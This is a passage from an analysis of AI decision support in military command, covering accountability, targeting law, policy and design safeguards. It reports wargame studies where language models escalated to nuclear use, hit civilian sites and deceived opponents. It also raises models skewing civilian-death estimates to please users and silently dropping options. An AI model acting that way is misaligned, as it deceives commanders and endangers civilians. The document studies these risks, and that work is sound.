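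Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy fighter but miss a moral reason not to attack. They think experienced people notice such reasons in a way that nobody can reduce to rules, and that engineers would probably have programmed this ability already if they could. But machine learning does not depend on written rules. Software recognises faces well, although nobody has fully written down how to do it. Wood and Rebera still support using systems whose workings are hidden, arguing that people with good judgment and a basic knowledge of such a system can use it responsibly.

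### Situations without precedent

Hunter and Bowen, in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that war requires abductive logic, whereas machine learning relies on inductive logic. Induction generalises from past cases. If the enemy has attacked at dawn nine times, the next attack will probably come at dawn. Abduction looks for an explanation of a surprising fact, as when a commander infers that the enemy's radios have gone silent because its headquarters is moving. Hunter and Bowen hold that more data or computing power cannot turn induction into abduction.

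Wilcox and Metcalf support this with a book by the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions from the Korean War to Ukraine and found no meaningful pattern. If there is no pattern, a system that learns patterns has little to learn from. Gallitelli retells an apocryphal story with a similar point. American officials fed all their data on the Vietnam War into a computer and asked when they would win. They returned after a weekend to read that they had won in 1965.

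Recent results in mathematics are strong evidence against the general claim that machines cannot go beyond precedent. In 2026, AI systems proved statements that had been open for decades, so they had no existing proof to copy. A finished proof is deductive, but finding one involves guessing which unproved statement would make the rest of the proof work, which is close to abduction.

A mathematical proof is easier to verify than a military judgment because a program can check every step. If a system finds a correct proof only once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 99% chance that it will find at least one in 5,000, and the checker will identify it. A staff with 5,000 explanations for an enemy's radio silence has to act on one without such a checker, and may not learn for weeks whether it chose well.

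A military problem, unlike a mathematical one, can also change while people work on it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an enemy to respond to good predictions by changing the problem, feeding false data to the software, or attacking the alliances and public support behind the war.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that advanced AI should shape command decisions even though humans may not be able to understand its most decisive recommendations. Mathematicians can accept a proof that nobody fully follows if they trust the program that checked it, but a commander has no comparable way to check a strategy nobody understands before carrying it out.

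AI systems may also rely on precedent when they should not. In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), language models played a set of Napoleonic wargames, and France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of earlier events in the game. The testing was limited, but it suggests that relying on a model may be more dangerous when a situation resembles a famous one than when it is completely unfamiliar.

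Human staffs make this mistake too, and Freedman's failure to find a pattern is as much a problem for officers who study old campaigns as for software. The novelty argument is therefore only a reason to distrust any untested explanation of what an enemy is doing, and it does not show that a person's explanation will be better.

### Responsibility for the result

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can foresee and control. The makers and users of such a machine cannot fully foresee or control its behaviour, and the machine itself cannot be held responsible, so for some harms nobody could fairly be held responsible. Three years later, Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He held that a just war requires somebody to be answerable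 for the deaths it causes. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical because none of the programmer, the commander or the machine could fairly be held responsible.

The usual reply is that commanders answer for what they deploy. Suppose testing shows that a system picks the wrong target 2% of the time, and a commander uses it for 500 strikes. The commander cannot know which strikes will go wrong, but has accepted that about ten will. That makes the commander answerable, just as the owner of a vicious dog is answerable for letting it loose without knowing whom it will bite. If nobody has measured the error rate, the commander is answerable for using the system without knowing how often it fails. Wood and Rebera note that using an unpredictable system may be negligent when its users can foresee the danger.

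With AI decision support, a commander approves every strike but chooses only from the options on the screen. Human approval may therefore still leave a gap in responsibility. Whether the commander can fairly answer for not choosing an option that never appeared depends on whether he or she could have known that something was missing.

A commander who reads "command post, 55%" can see that 45% is unexplained, and is at fault if they don't ask about it. If the screen instead reads "command post, confirmed" because a filter hides any possibility below 20%, a commander who chose the filter or knew about it should answer for what it hid. If a contractor set the filter and told nobody at the headquarters, blaming the commander would be unfair, unless the commander had the time and an independent source to check the target but didn't.

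In that last case, other people are responsible: the contractor, the officials who bought the system, and perhaps the officers who tested it. Few harms are nobody's responsibility. More often, responsibility is scattered among people who each made a small choice, often years earlier, and none of whom ordered the strike. The commander's signature can hide this by making it look as though one person decided everything.

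Some commanders may be comfortable with a plan that balances every objective. Denzel observes that such a plan offers plausible deniability, because a bad outcome then seems to come from the planning process. If a commander instead names the main effort and the risks accepted for it, others can later examine that decision.

### The law of targeting

The law of war places several duties on anyone who plans or orders an attack. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains them in an analysis of the Minab strike.

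Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A barracks that has become a school no longer qualifies. If there is doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, the attacker must presume it still does.

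Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to take constant care during the operation. Feasibility depends on the time and resources available, so a staff planning a strike on a fixed building must do more than a crew under fire.

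Individuals face punishment under narrower rules. A war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge. Military commanders can also be responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known of it and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its service members can be court-martialed for dereliction of duty, which covers negligence.

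The requirement of intent gives commanders an incentive to have less shown on their screens, because intent is harder to prove when they know less. The duty of precaution works against this incentive because it covers what people could have checked, not only what they knew, and applies during planning as well as at approval. Just Security argues that legal responsibility for verification cannot pass to an algorithm.

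Lawyers often say that proportionality in particular requires human judgment. The law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, and the advantage depends on the rest of the campaign. Suppose a strike on a bridge would probably kill six civilians. Destroying the bridge may be vital the day before an enemy offensive but achieve nothing a week later, after the enemy has withdrawn. Software may predict the deaths accurately both times, but somebody still has to judge how much the bridge matters and whether six deaths are too many.

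Supporters of delegation argue that armed forces already express much of their judgment about civilian harm in numbers. The US military, for example, has required a more senior officer's approval for strikes expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. Software could apply such a limit consistently and record how it reached each result. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could eventually follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do.

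A fixed limit on civilian deaths cannot replace a commander's judgment. A limit of ten would allow a strike that kills five civilians to hit a lone lookout, but forbid one that kills eleven and stops a massacre. More capable software could weigh each case using values people had set, and might do it better than a tired officer. But Just Security describes proportionality as a good-faith assessment made at the time of targeting, and it is hard to say what good faith would mean for software. The case for human evaluation therefore depends less on accuracy than on having a person who can defend how lives were weighed against military advantage.

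### Escalation in simulated crises

Experiments in which language models play national leaders come close to the war-gaming machine that Wiener imagined. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early experiment with five models, all now long out of date. According to a Stanford HAI policy brief, all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The most escalatory model was the only one without a common form of safety training based on human feedback.

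In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted this design to test whether language models comply with the law of targeting. In each of 90 simulations, one model played all six nations in a 14-turn air war, choosing three actions per nation per turn from a menu of 30. Llama 3.1 attacked at least one purely civilian site in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. The models also chose more harmful strikes as the war went on. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use site rose from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

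These rates depend partly on how many chances a model had. In each simulation, six nations took three actions in each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 choices. Five of the 30 options were attacks on civilian sites, so picking at random would produce about 42 such attacks per simulation. Llama averaged 3.5 and Gemini 0.9. The models mostly avoided civilian targets, but not reliably enough to advise on targeting. Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged aggression because half the options were strikes. The study also had no human players for comparison.

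In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play two invented superpowers in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a side's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

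At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing. Threats rarely worked, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear actions. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the already extreme action it had chosen.

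In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its matches against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, and the highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from nuclear posturing to threats of strategic nuclear attack. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that a model that is restrained in tests without time pressure may escalate in a crisis.

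The games also tested how models cope with a deceptive opponent. In one, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack. Gemini had noted that its opponent's words and actions did not match, but still predicted a conventional move. In another, Gemini wrote that repeated bluffs might conceal a real strike, but forecast only a threat. It had the evidence it needed but drew the wrong conclusion, as human intelligence services have also done.

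Researchers disagree about the cause of the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the training texts. The literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private.

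League and Dawson instead suspect the rules of the games. They gave models a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states and let each side choose its own goals. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear war. However, they played only a few games of each version, and their models wrote their moves freely, whereas Payne's picked from a list. Either could explain why the models found ways out of the crisis in the first two versions. If the assigned goal caused the war, the fault lay in the purpose people put into the game, much as Wiener feared.

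None of these games tested how a model advises a real leader. Panda and Reddie stress that wargames played by models provide data about the models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. A player also has to pursue victory, whereas an adviser can recommend waiting, and a leader can ask the adviser for reasons or consult someone else.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing advice in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the countries and wording and running each prompt five times produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. Recommendations for actual use were rare, making up at most 1.9% of any model's answers.

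A 1.9% chance of nuclear use per decision looks far safer than nuclear use in 95% of games, but part of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average, so each involved roughly 30 decisions. If every decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, 44% of games would include it. A low rate per answer can therefore still be dangerous if leaders consult a model repeatedly during a crisis.

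An AI adviser's inconsistency may be a bigger problem than its aggression. Only 43% of the escalation prompts got the same answer in all five runs. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three chose them more often when the prompt added a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. Some of this variation may be sensible, since countries differ and survival matters. But a leader who asks once sees one confident answer and can't tell that a second run might have given a different one.

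RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that refusing to use AI for analysis would also be risky, because leaders would rely on narrower evidence and smaller samples. This is a good reason to simulate a crisis hundreds of times and study where it escalates out of control, but not to act on the recommendation from a single run.

### Lost skills and the difficulty of reversal

Wiener was thinking of machines too fast to stop, but people can also gradually lose the ability to step in. Officers who stop writing plans get worse at it, and they need that skill to spot flaws in the software's plans and to take over if the software fails. A force that cedes planning may therefore have nobody who can plan well when it wants the authority back.

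Army doctrine distinguishes the art of command, which includes judgment, intuition and leadership, from the science of control, which covers the procedures and information systems that support command. Wilcox and Metcalf warn that perfecting control through AI could cause the art of command to waste away. They offer no measurements, and their forecast concerns officers who have not yet spent a career with such software. But armed forces can lose skills even without AI taking over the work. Jack Shanahan said this had happened with targeting.

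A headquarters could also quickly lose the ability to plan without software. If its officers serve for three years and their replacements have only ever planned with software, nobody who has planned without it will remain after three years. A force that has also cut its staff because software did the work would have to recruit people as well as retrain them.

Goldfarb and Lindsay, by contrast, expect AI to make skilled people more necessary, including junior personnel who can question a prediction and reprogram a system. Both forecasts could come true, with forces needing more judgment while giving officers less practice at it. Armed forces can also restore a skill they have dropped. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, partly because satellite navigation is vulnerable to attack. But command is harder to teach than celestial navigation, which midshipmen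 can practise on any clear night.

How hard it is to take authority back matters most when nobody is sure that ceding it will work. Suppose ceding authority has a 70% chance of gaining 10 units a year and a 30% chance of losing 20, and one year is enough to find out which. Over five years, a force that can take authority back after a bad first year expects to gain 29 units, while one that can never take it back expects to gain only 5. A force that spends the first year on a trial at one-tenth of the scale, then expands it if it works and ends it if it doesn't, expects to gain 28.1.

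With these numbers, the trial loses almost nothing if the decision is reversible and gains a great deal if it is not. The argument supports ceding authority slowly and keeping some officers in practice. It doesn't support refusing forever, because ceding authority has a positive expected value here even if it can't be reversed.

### Arguments that apply even when a human decides

Sparrow's argument is weakest when a person approves each strike, because he was writing about weapons that choose targets themselves. The argument about aims applies equally in both cases, because if designers have valued a strike on a clinic at −10, that judgment affects the ranking whether a commander or a computer gives the final order.

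The legal rule of proportionality requires a commander who approves a strike to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, but the commander can use only the facts available. If the software has underestimated civilian deaths or left out a safer option, the commander may weigh the wrong things in good faith. The duty of precaution is more useful against bad framing because it requires checks before the commander sees a recommendation.

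A commander can reject an odd or aggressive recommendation, which reduces the danger from unprecedented situations and escalation. That safeguard fails if the software misclassifies a new situation as a familiar one and shows only the familiar responses. It is also weaker if the software runs only once, because the commander cannot see how much its answers vary.

Skills can fade even in a headquarters that never cedes formal authority, because approving plans doesn't exercise the same skills as making them. The effects may also reach well beyond one headquarters. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute asks whether commanders who rely on AI at every level would create a new kind of centralisation, in an imperfect model instead of at the top of the chain of command. Each commander would still have the right to depart from a failing plan, as mission command intends, but they might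 all be choosing from the same few alternatives.

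## Rules and design measures that keep the choice with the commander

A commander can reject every plan on an AI system's list, but the best plan may not be on it. Rules that protect only the right to reject plans therefore leave much of the decision unprotected. US policy consists mostly of such rules, and they cover weapons better than the decision-support software that commanders consult about using them.

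### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate".

The directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Developers must test both kinds realistically, including against an enemy trying to defeat them, and must provide controls that trained operators readily understand. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attack. The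 deputy secretary can waive this requirement in urgent cases.

The directive covers only weapons, so its standards do not apply to rankings from Maven, which does not fire anything. They do apply to software that points out potential targets or ranks selected ones inside a semi-autonomous weapon. This boundary is odd because the same ranking program apparently has to meet the standards if it is part of a missile launcher, but not if it runs in a headquarters and produces a list for officers to act on.

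The department's five AI principles, adopted in 2020, apply to all its AI. One is that staff should be able to audit the methods and data sources. But a programmer deciding whether to display a 15% chance that a building is a clinic won't find the answer in principles this general.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software "kill chain", which runs from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Either change could bring more testing and better displays, but the directive's existing wording would still not protect the commander's choice. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if the operator keeps control over "the decision to select individual targets", and an officer who approves a strike on the only building shown on the screen has arguably made that decision.

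The directive also aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. Whoever approved the strike on the school in Minab presumably intended to hit that building, believing it was a naval facility. An extended directive would therefore need a separate requirement for what a system must show.

Annett and Giordano set out five levels of autonomy in the second part of *Losing the Loop*. They see framing effects at level 2, where software only makes predictions and prioritises options, and they want people at that level to question the model's assumptions and logic. Software first selects and acts by itself at level 4, roughly where the directive's senior reviews begin.

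### Changes to the rules

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The latest public version of the directive still appears to be the one from January 2023.

The order's main aim is faster adoption. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. It also calls for common testing methods, a training curriculum and AI that people can monitor and correct. A separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, also due within 90 days, could cover decision support even if the directive does not.

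A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could increase the risk of friendly fire and civilian harm. He asked how the new directive would guard against mistakes in "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", and which staff would work to prevent any resulting civilian harm.

Congress may write some of these rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a defence bill that a Senate committee finished drafting on 10 June. The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but also requires that operators be able to supervise a system and step in, that the system record the data and logic behind target selection, and that the Pentagon collect reports of failures and near misses. It bars AI from deciding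 to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

The records would help investigators after a strike like the one in Minab. But a record of why software selected one building may not include the buildings, explanations or plans that it discarded, so the law would need to mention those too. Enforcement could also be weak, because the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, and the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

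The planned Autonomous Warfare Command will probably affect drones more than decision support. Hegseth announced it on 30 September as a way to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time. The approved mission, to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces quickly, does not mention human judgment.

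Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. In September 2025, 42 of them issued a joint statement supporting a move to negotiations (discussed in an article on command responsibility on The Cove, an Australian Army website). The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets, so a treaty might not cover software that only recommends targets.

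### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners prefer the standard of meaningful human control, which requires control to be informed and effective as well as formal. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who helps design or operate the system must understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

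They were writing about systems that act, such as autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. Their conditions also apply to decision support if we treat the commander and the software as one system whose output is the decision.

In the building example, the danger of hitting a clinic is one of the commander's strongest reasons not to strike. Suppose the chance of a command post stays at 55%, and let q be the chance of a clinic, with the store and the empty building sharing the rest. Striking is then worth 4.6 − 58q, and watching is worth 3.3 whatever q is. A commander who sees every possibility and option should therefore switch from striking to watching once q passes about 2%. A commander who sees only "command post, 55%" strikes at any q from 0 to 45%. Because that decision doesn't depend on the chance of a clinic, it fails the tracking condition, even though the commander reasoned sensibly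 and gave the order.

Tracking does not fully protect commanders, because designers' reasons count too. Software could respond perfectly to its contractor's priorities and still take the decision away from the officer using it. To protect command, the system has to respond to the commander's reasons, within limits set by law and higher headquarters.

Tracing can fail when one person has the relevant knowledge and another has the responsibility. For example, an engineer may know about a hidden filter while the commander who answers for the strike does not. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that involves AI targeting software. This would only settle in advance whom to blame unless that person also knew about the filter and could change it.

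### Who may set limits inside the system

An armed force that buys a commercial model also gets the supplier's choices about how the model behaves. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over how much control a supplier may keep over that behavior.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain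 risk.

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco set aside one designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

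Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's concern, arguing that a commander cannot plan with confidence around a vital system if its supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), a lawyer for Anthropic replied in the appeals case that the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs.

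Crootof sees the dispute as a contractor warning that its product was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Crootof takes such a warning seriously because contractors usually have reasons to exaggerate what their products can do, but also thinks private companies are an inadequate check on the military, because they want future contracts and the government generally protects them from liability for defects.

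Thayer's concern about reliability is reasonable even if the Pentagon's response was excessive, but it also applies to suppliers that accept every lawful use. These suppliers still train their models to weigh one consideration against another, perhaps without having thought about military planning. Park's experiments suggest that users may not be able to undo this training with prompts.

The June order addresses only part of this. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. This would stop a supplier from altering a model halfway through a campaign, but it would not reveal the priorities already in the model at delivery, and preventing further changes would preserve them.

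A hidden limit on an AI system threatens a commander's control more than an openly declared one. If a contract rules out some use, planners know about the gap and can fill it by other means, but if a model ranks certain plans low because of its training, those plans may disappear without anyone noticing. A sensible division would have the law set the outer limits, senior officials set the values for civilian harm, and the commander set the aims of the operation. Suppliers could still build in limits but would have to disclose them, and a model would have to indicate when it had declined to propose an option.

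Using several suppliers would also help, because a headquarters could give two models the same intelligence and compare their lists. But companies train their models on much of the same public text, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent analysts.

### Showing rival explanations and rejected options

Talbert wants doctrine to specify when a system must display competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty. This is the most direct remedy for bad framing because it shows the commander what the software would otherwise leave out. In the building example, the commander sees the third screen instead of the first and chooses to watch rather than strike.

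If one extra explanation takes 20 seconds to read, 1,000 targets require five and a half more hours of reading. A system should therefore show only possibilities that could change the decision, and filtering by probability alone is a poor way to find them. In the example, the 20% chance of a store would not change the decision, but a 3% chance of a clinic would. The filter has to account for how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is, so someone with authority has to supply those values.

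The list of options should also include doing nothing and gathering more information, with an accurate account of what would happen under each. Otherwise, a system could meet the requirement for several options by adding two hopeless plans to the one it ranks highest.

Evidence for the measure is indirect. *Black Box Warfare* found that explanations led Israeli personnel to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, but explaining one recommendation is different from showing the alternatives to it. The measure also works only if the software has generated an alternative. The database entry for the school in Minab contained one label, so Maven might have had no alternative to show.

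### Making old information expire

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli argues that US policy requires human judgment but provides no mechanism to ensure it. He proposes a control outside the AI model that checks whether a person has authorised a serious action and stops the action if not. This control could deal with old labels. Keeping it outside the model matters because an enemy who can manipulate the model's inputs may be able to override the model's own restraints.

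Oktenli writes about systems that act, but a target database could also default to inaction. An entry would drop off the strike list unless a person had recently confirmed it from a fresh source. Under this rule, the school's entry would have expired years before the war.

If a command keeps 10,000 fixed targets and an analyst spends ten minutes checking each one every three months, the checks take about 6,700 hours a year, or the work of four full-time analysts. Analysts can do this before a war, when they have more time. Central Command has already tightened its rules for refreshing targets, but an expiry date would not depend on anyone remembering to apply them. A building could still change use after its last check, so planned strikes would need a final check as well.

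### Separating the finder from the authoriser

Talbert also proposes that the person who finds a target with AI should not be the one who authorises the strike. An analyst who has spent an hour tracking a vehicle may be more reluctant to abandon the target than someone who has not. The US military already largely separates these roles when it strikes fleeting targets. Small units may not have enough people to do this, so Talbert suggests a short break or a second check instead.

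The benefit depends on whether the two people use different information. Suppose each misses 40% of wrong targets. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only 16% of them. If both rely on the same misleading screen, they may miss the same targets, and the rate stays at 40%. Several people handled the Minab site between the analyst's note in 2019 and the strike, so having more people was not enough. The authoriser needs at least one source that the finder's software did not select, such as a recent photograph or a call to a unit nearby.

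### Recording a judgment before seeing the score

Confidence scores can anchor people's judgment, so Talbert would hide the scores at first. The analyst would see the system's recommendation and record a judgment before seeing the score. This adds a few seconds, and a headquarters could use the record to see how often the score changed an analyst's mind.

This order hides the number, but the analyst still sees the recommendation, which can itself act as an anchor. A stricter version would show the analyst the image, ask what it contains, and only then reveal the software's output. The West Point experiment used this stricter order, but it had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it does not show how much the order helped.

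When analysts have more targets than they can review, hiding the confidence scores prevents them from starting with the doubtful ones. A supervisor who sees the scores could assign the doubtful targets first without showing analysts the scores. The supervisor should also include some high-confidence targets, because a false label can have a high score.

Talbert also points out that if approving a target takes one click and questioning it takes five, a tired officer will tend to approve. Making the two equally easy takes almost no effort. Crootof notes that a confusing navigation display contributed to the 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on the destroyer USS John S. McCain.

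### Giving a reason in one sentence

Before authorising a strike, the officer would state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now, and would pause if no plain reason came to mind. Stating 1,000 sentences at 15 seconds each would take a little over four hours. The sentences would also record what the officer believed, which helps to meet the tracing condition.

In the Minab case, however, "this is a Revolutionary Guard naval facility" would have been a clear and confident sentence. The rule would have been more useful if it had required a dated fact from outside the system, such as "photographs from last Tuesday show naval vehicles at the gate". An officer who could not supply one would have learned that nobody had checked.

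Talbert acknowledges that compliance can become a formality. After a hundred strikes, officers may paste the same reason each time or have a chatbot write it. A supervisor can look for identical wording, but Talbert thinks the measure depends on whether commanders treat giving a reason as a professional duty.

### Several framings, and people first

Planning allows broader measures because it usually takes hours or days. Denzel's method of comparing several AI-generated framings takes planners some time, though much less than writing each version by hand. Suppose each of three framings has a 20% chance of leaving out something important. If the omissions are independent, the chance that all three leave it out is 0.8%. If the omission comes from the model's training or the staff's description of the problem, all three framings share it and the chance stays at 20%. The experience in Japan is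 encouraging but not conclusive.

The commander and staff could also frame the problem before anyone opens the software, by writing down the aim, what would count as failure, how long they have, and at least two possible approaches. This should reduce anchoring, because the software's plan would no longer be the first one the staff sees. They could also compare the software's list of approaches with their own and ask why any of theirs are missing.

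People who frame a problem first can also pass their blind spots to the model, as may have happened with the War College scenario that left out Taiwan. A staff should therefore give the model the raw intelligence, withhold its own framing at first, and then compare the two versions. Forces could do this without buying anything, though producing two independent framings may take an extra hour. No published trial has tested the measure with officers, but the Army's design methodology already calls for commanders to lead the framing in person.

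### Procurement and training

A headquarters can inspect filters only if its contract gives it access to them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to buy only decision support that reliably follows its users' intent, resists manipulation and leaves readable records of its reasoning. They worry about hidden faults. For example, a model might favor easy, low-value targets because those scored well in training, or lower its estimates of civilian deaths because its users prefer low numbers. Readable records would expose some of these faults, but a model's written reasoning may not fully account for its answer.

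A contract should also require a list of every filter and threshold, the name of the person who can change each one, and a log of what each filter or threshold removed. This would mean more storage and more work for suppliers, who may consider the settings commercial secrets. But if a force lets suppliers keep the settings secret, its commanders cannot know what their screens leave out.

Tests should include people who try to fool the system. Crootof describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines got past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some turned somersaults, some hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree.

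An average score is also a poor guide to how an AI system will do on a particular job. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, cites tests by the evaluation group METR in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model could do. Nichols, who runs dozens of AI agents at home as a hobby, wants commanders to qualify agents on specific mission tasks, much as they qualify people, and to remain responsible for every risk. For a targeting tool, one of those tasks should be detecting when a building's label is out of date.

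The June order requires a training curriculum that covers the limitations of current AI as well as its uses. To counter bad framing, officers need practice in asking what is missing from a screen, who set its filters and which sources the software did not use. Since the word "tested" was enough to sway the West Point cadets, training should also teach officers to ask what the tests measured. This practice takes up course time, and the habit will fade in headquarters that never give officers time to ask.

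Crootof proposes that institutions compensate civilians harmed by accidents, even when no one has committed a crime. Having to pay for mistakes would give armed forces a reason to buy better systems.

### Measuring whether commanders still decide

Armed forces could find out how much authority their commanders still have by running tests, many of them in ordinary exercises.

A headquarters could test its officers by inserting wrong targets into an exercise and counting how many they catch. Airport security services run a similar test by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray scans of real luggage. If 2% of proposals are wrong, officers have to review about 3,000 ordinary cases to meet 60 errors, whereas an exercise can include 60 in a week. If they catch 45 of the 60, the estimated detection rate is 75%, give or take about 11 percentage points.

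The planted errors should be of two kinds. In the first, the contrary evidence is on the screen, so missing it suggests automation bias. In the second, the evidence is only in a source outside the software, so officers must look beyond the screen to catch the error. A headquarters that did well on the first kind and badly on the second would have a framing problem. Planted errors must be kept out of live operations, where a missed one could kill people. Officers may be more alert in an exercise, so the results probably overstate how many errors they would catch in a real operation.

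Refusal rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret, and they are more useful when the headquarters also knows how often the software is wrong. Suppose audits find that 5% of proposed targets are wrong and officers refuse 1% of all proposals. Even if every refusal is correct, officers are approving at least four out of five wrong targets. A refusal rate of 5% would not prove that the refused targets are the wrong ones. A headquarters should also count how often commanders change a plan or ask for an option that was not on the list, since both show that they are doing more than accepting or rejecting proposals.

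The experiment suggested earlier, in which two groups of officers get the same case with different menus, would test the effect of framing most directly. Suppose 70 out of 100 officers order a strike when the screen offers only striking or doing nothing, and 30 out of 100 do so when it also offers watching. The difference in menus would then have changed the decision for roughly 40% of officers, give or take about 13 percentage points. Researchers could repeat the test with a measure in place, such as a rule that officers must write down their own options first. If the gap fell from 40 points to 10, the measure would have restored much of the officers' control.

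The headquarters can also use these tests to set a minimum review time. If officers catch 75% of planted errors in ten minutes, 70% in five and 20% in one, approval after one minute is largely a formality. The headquarters could then require at least five minutes of review for deliberate strikes, or admit that it has delegated the decision to the AI when strikes are approved faster.

### What survives time pressure

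Talbert accepts that some of these measures are impractical when a crew has only seconds to defend itself, and warns that people under pressure will find ways around them. The table shows a rough judgment of how each measure would fare.

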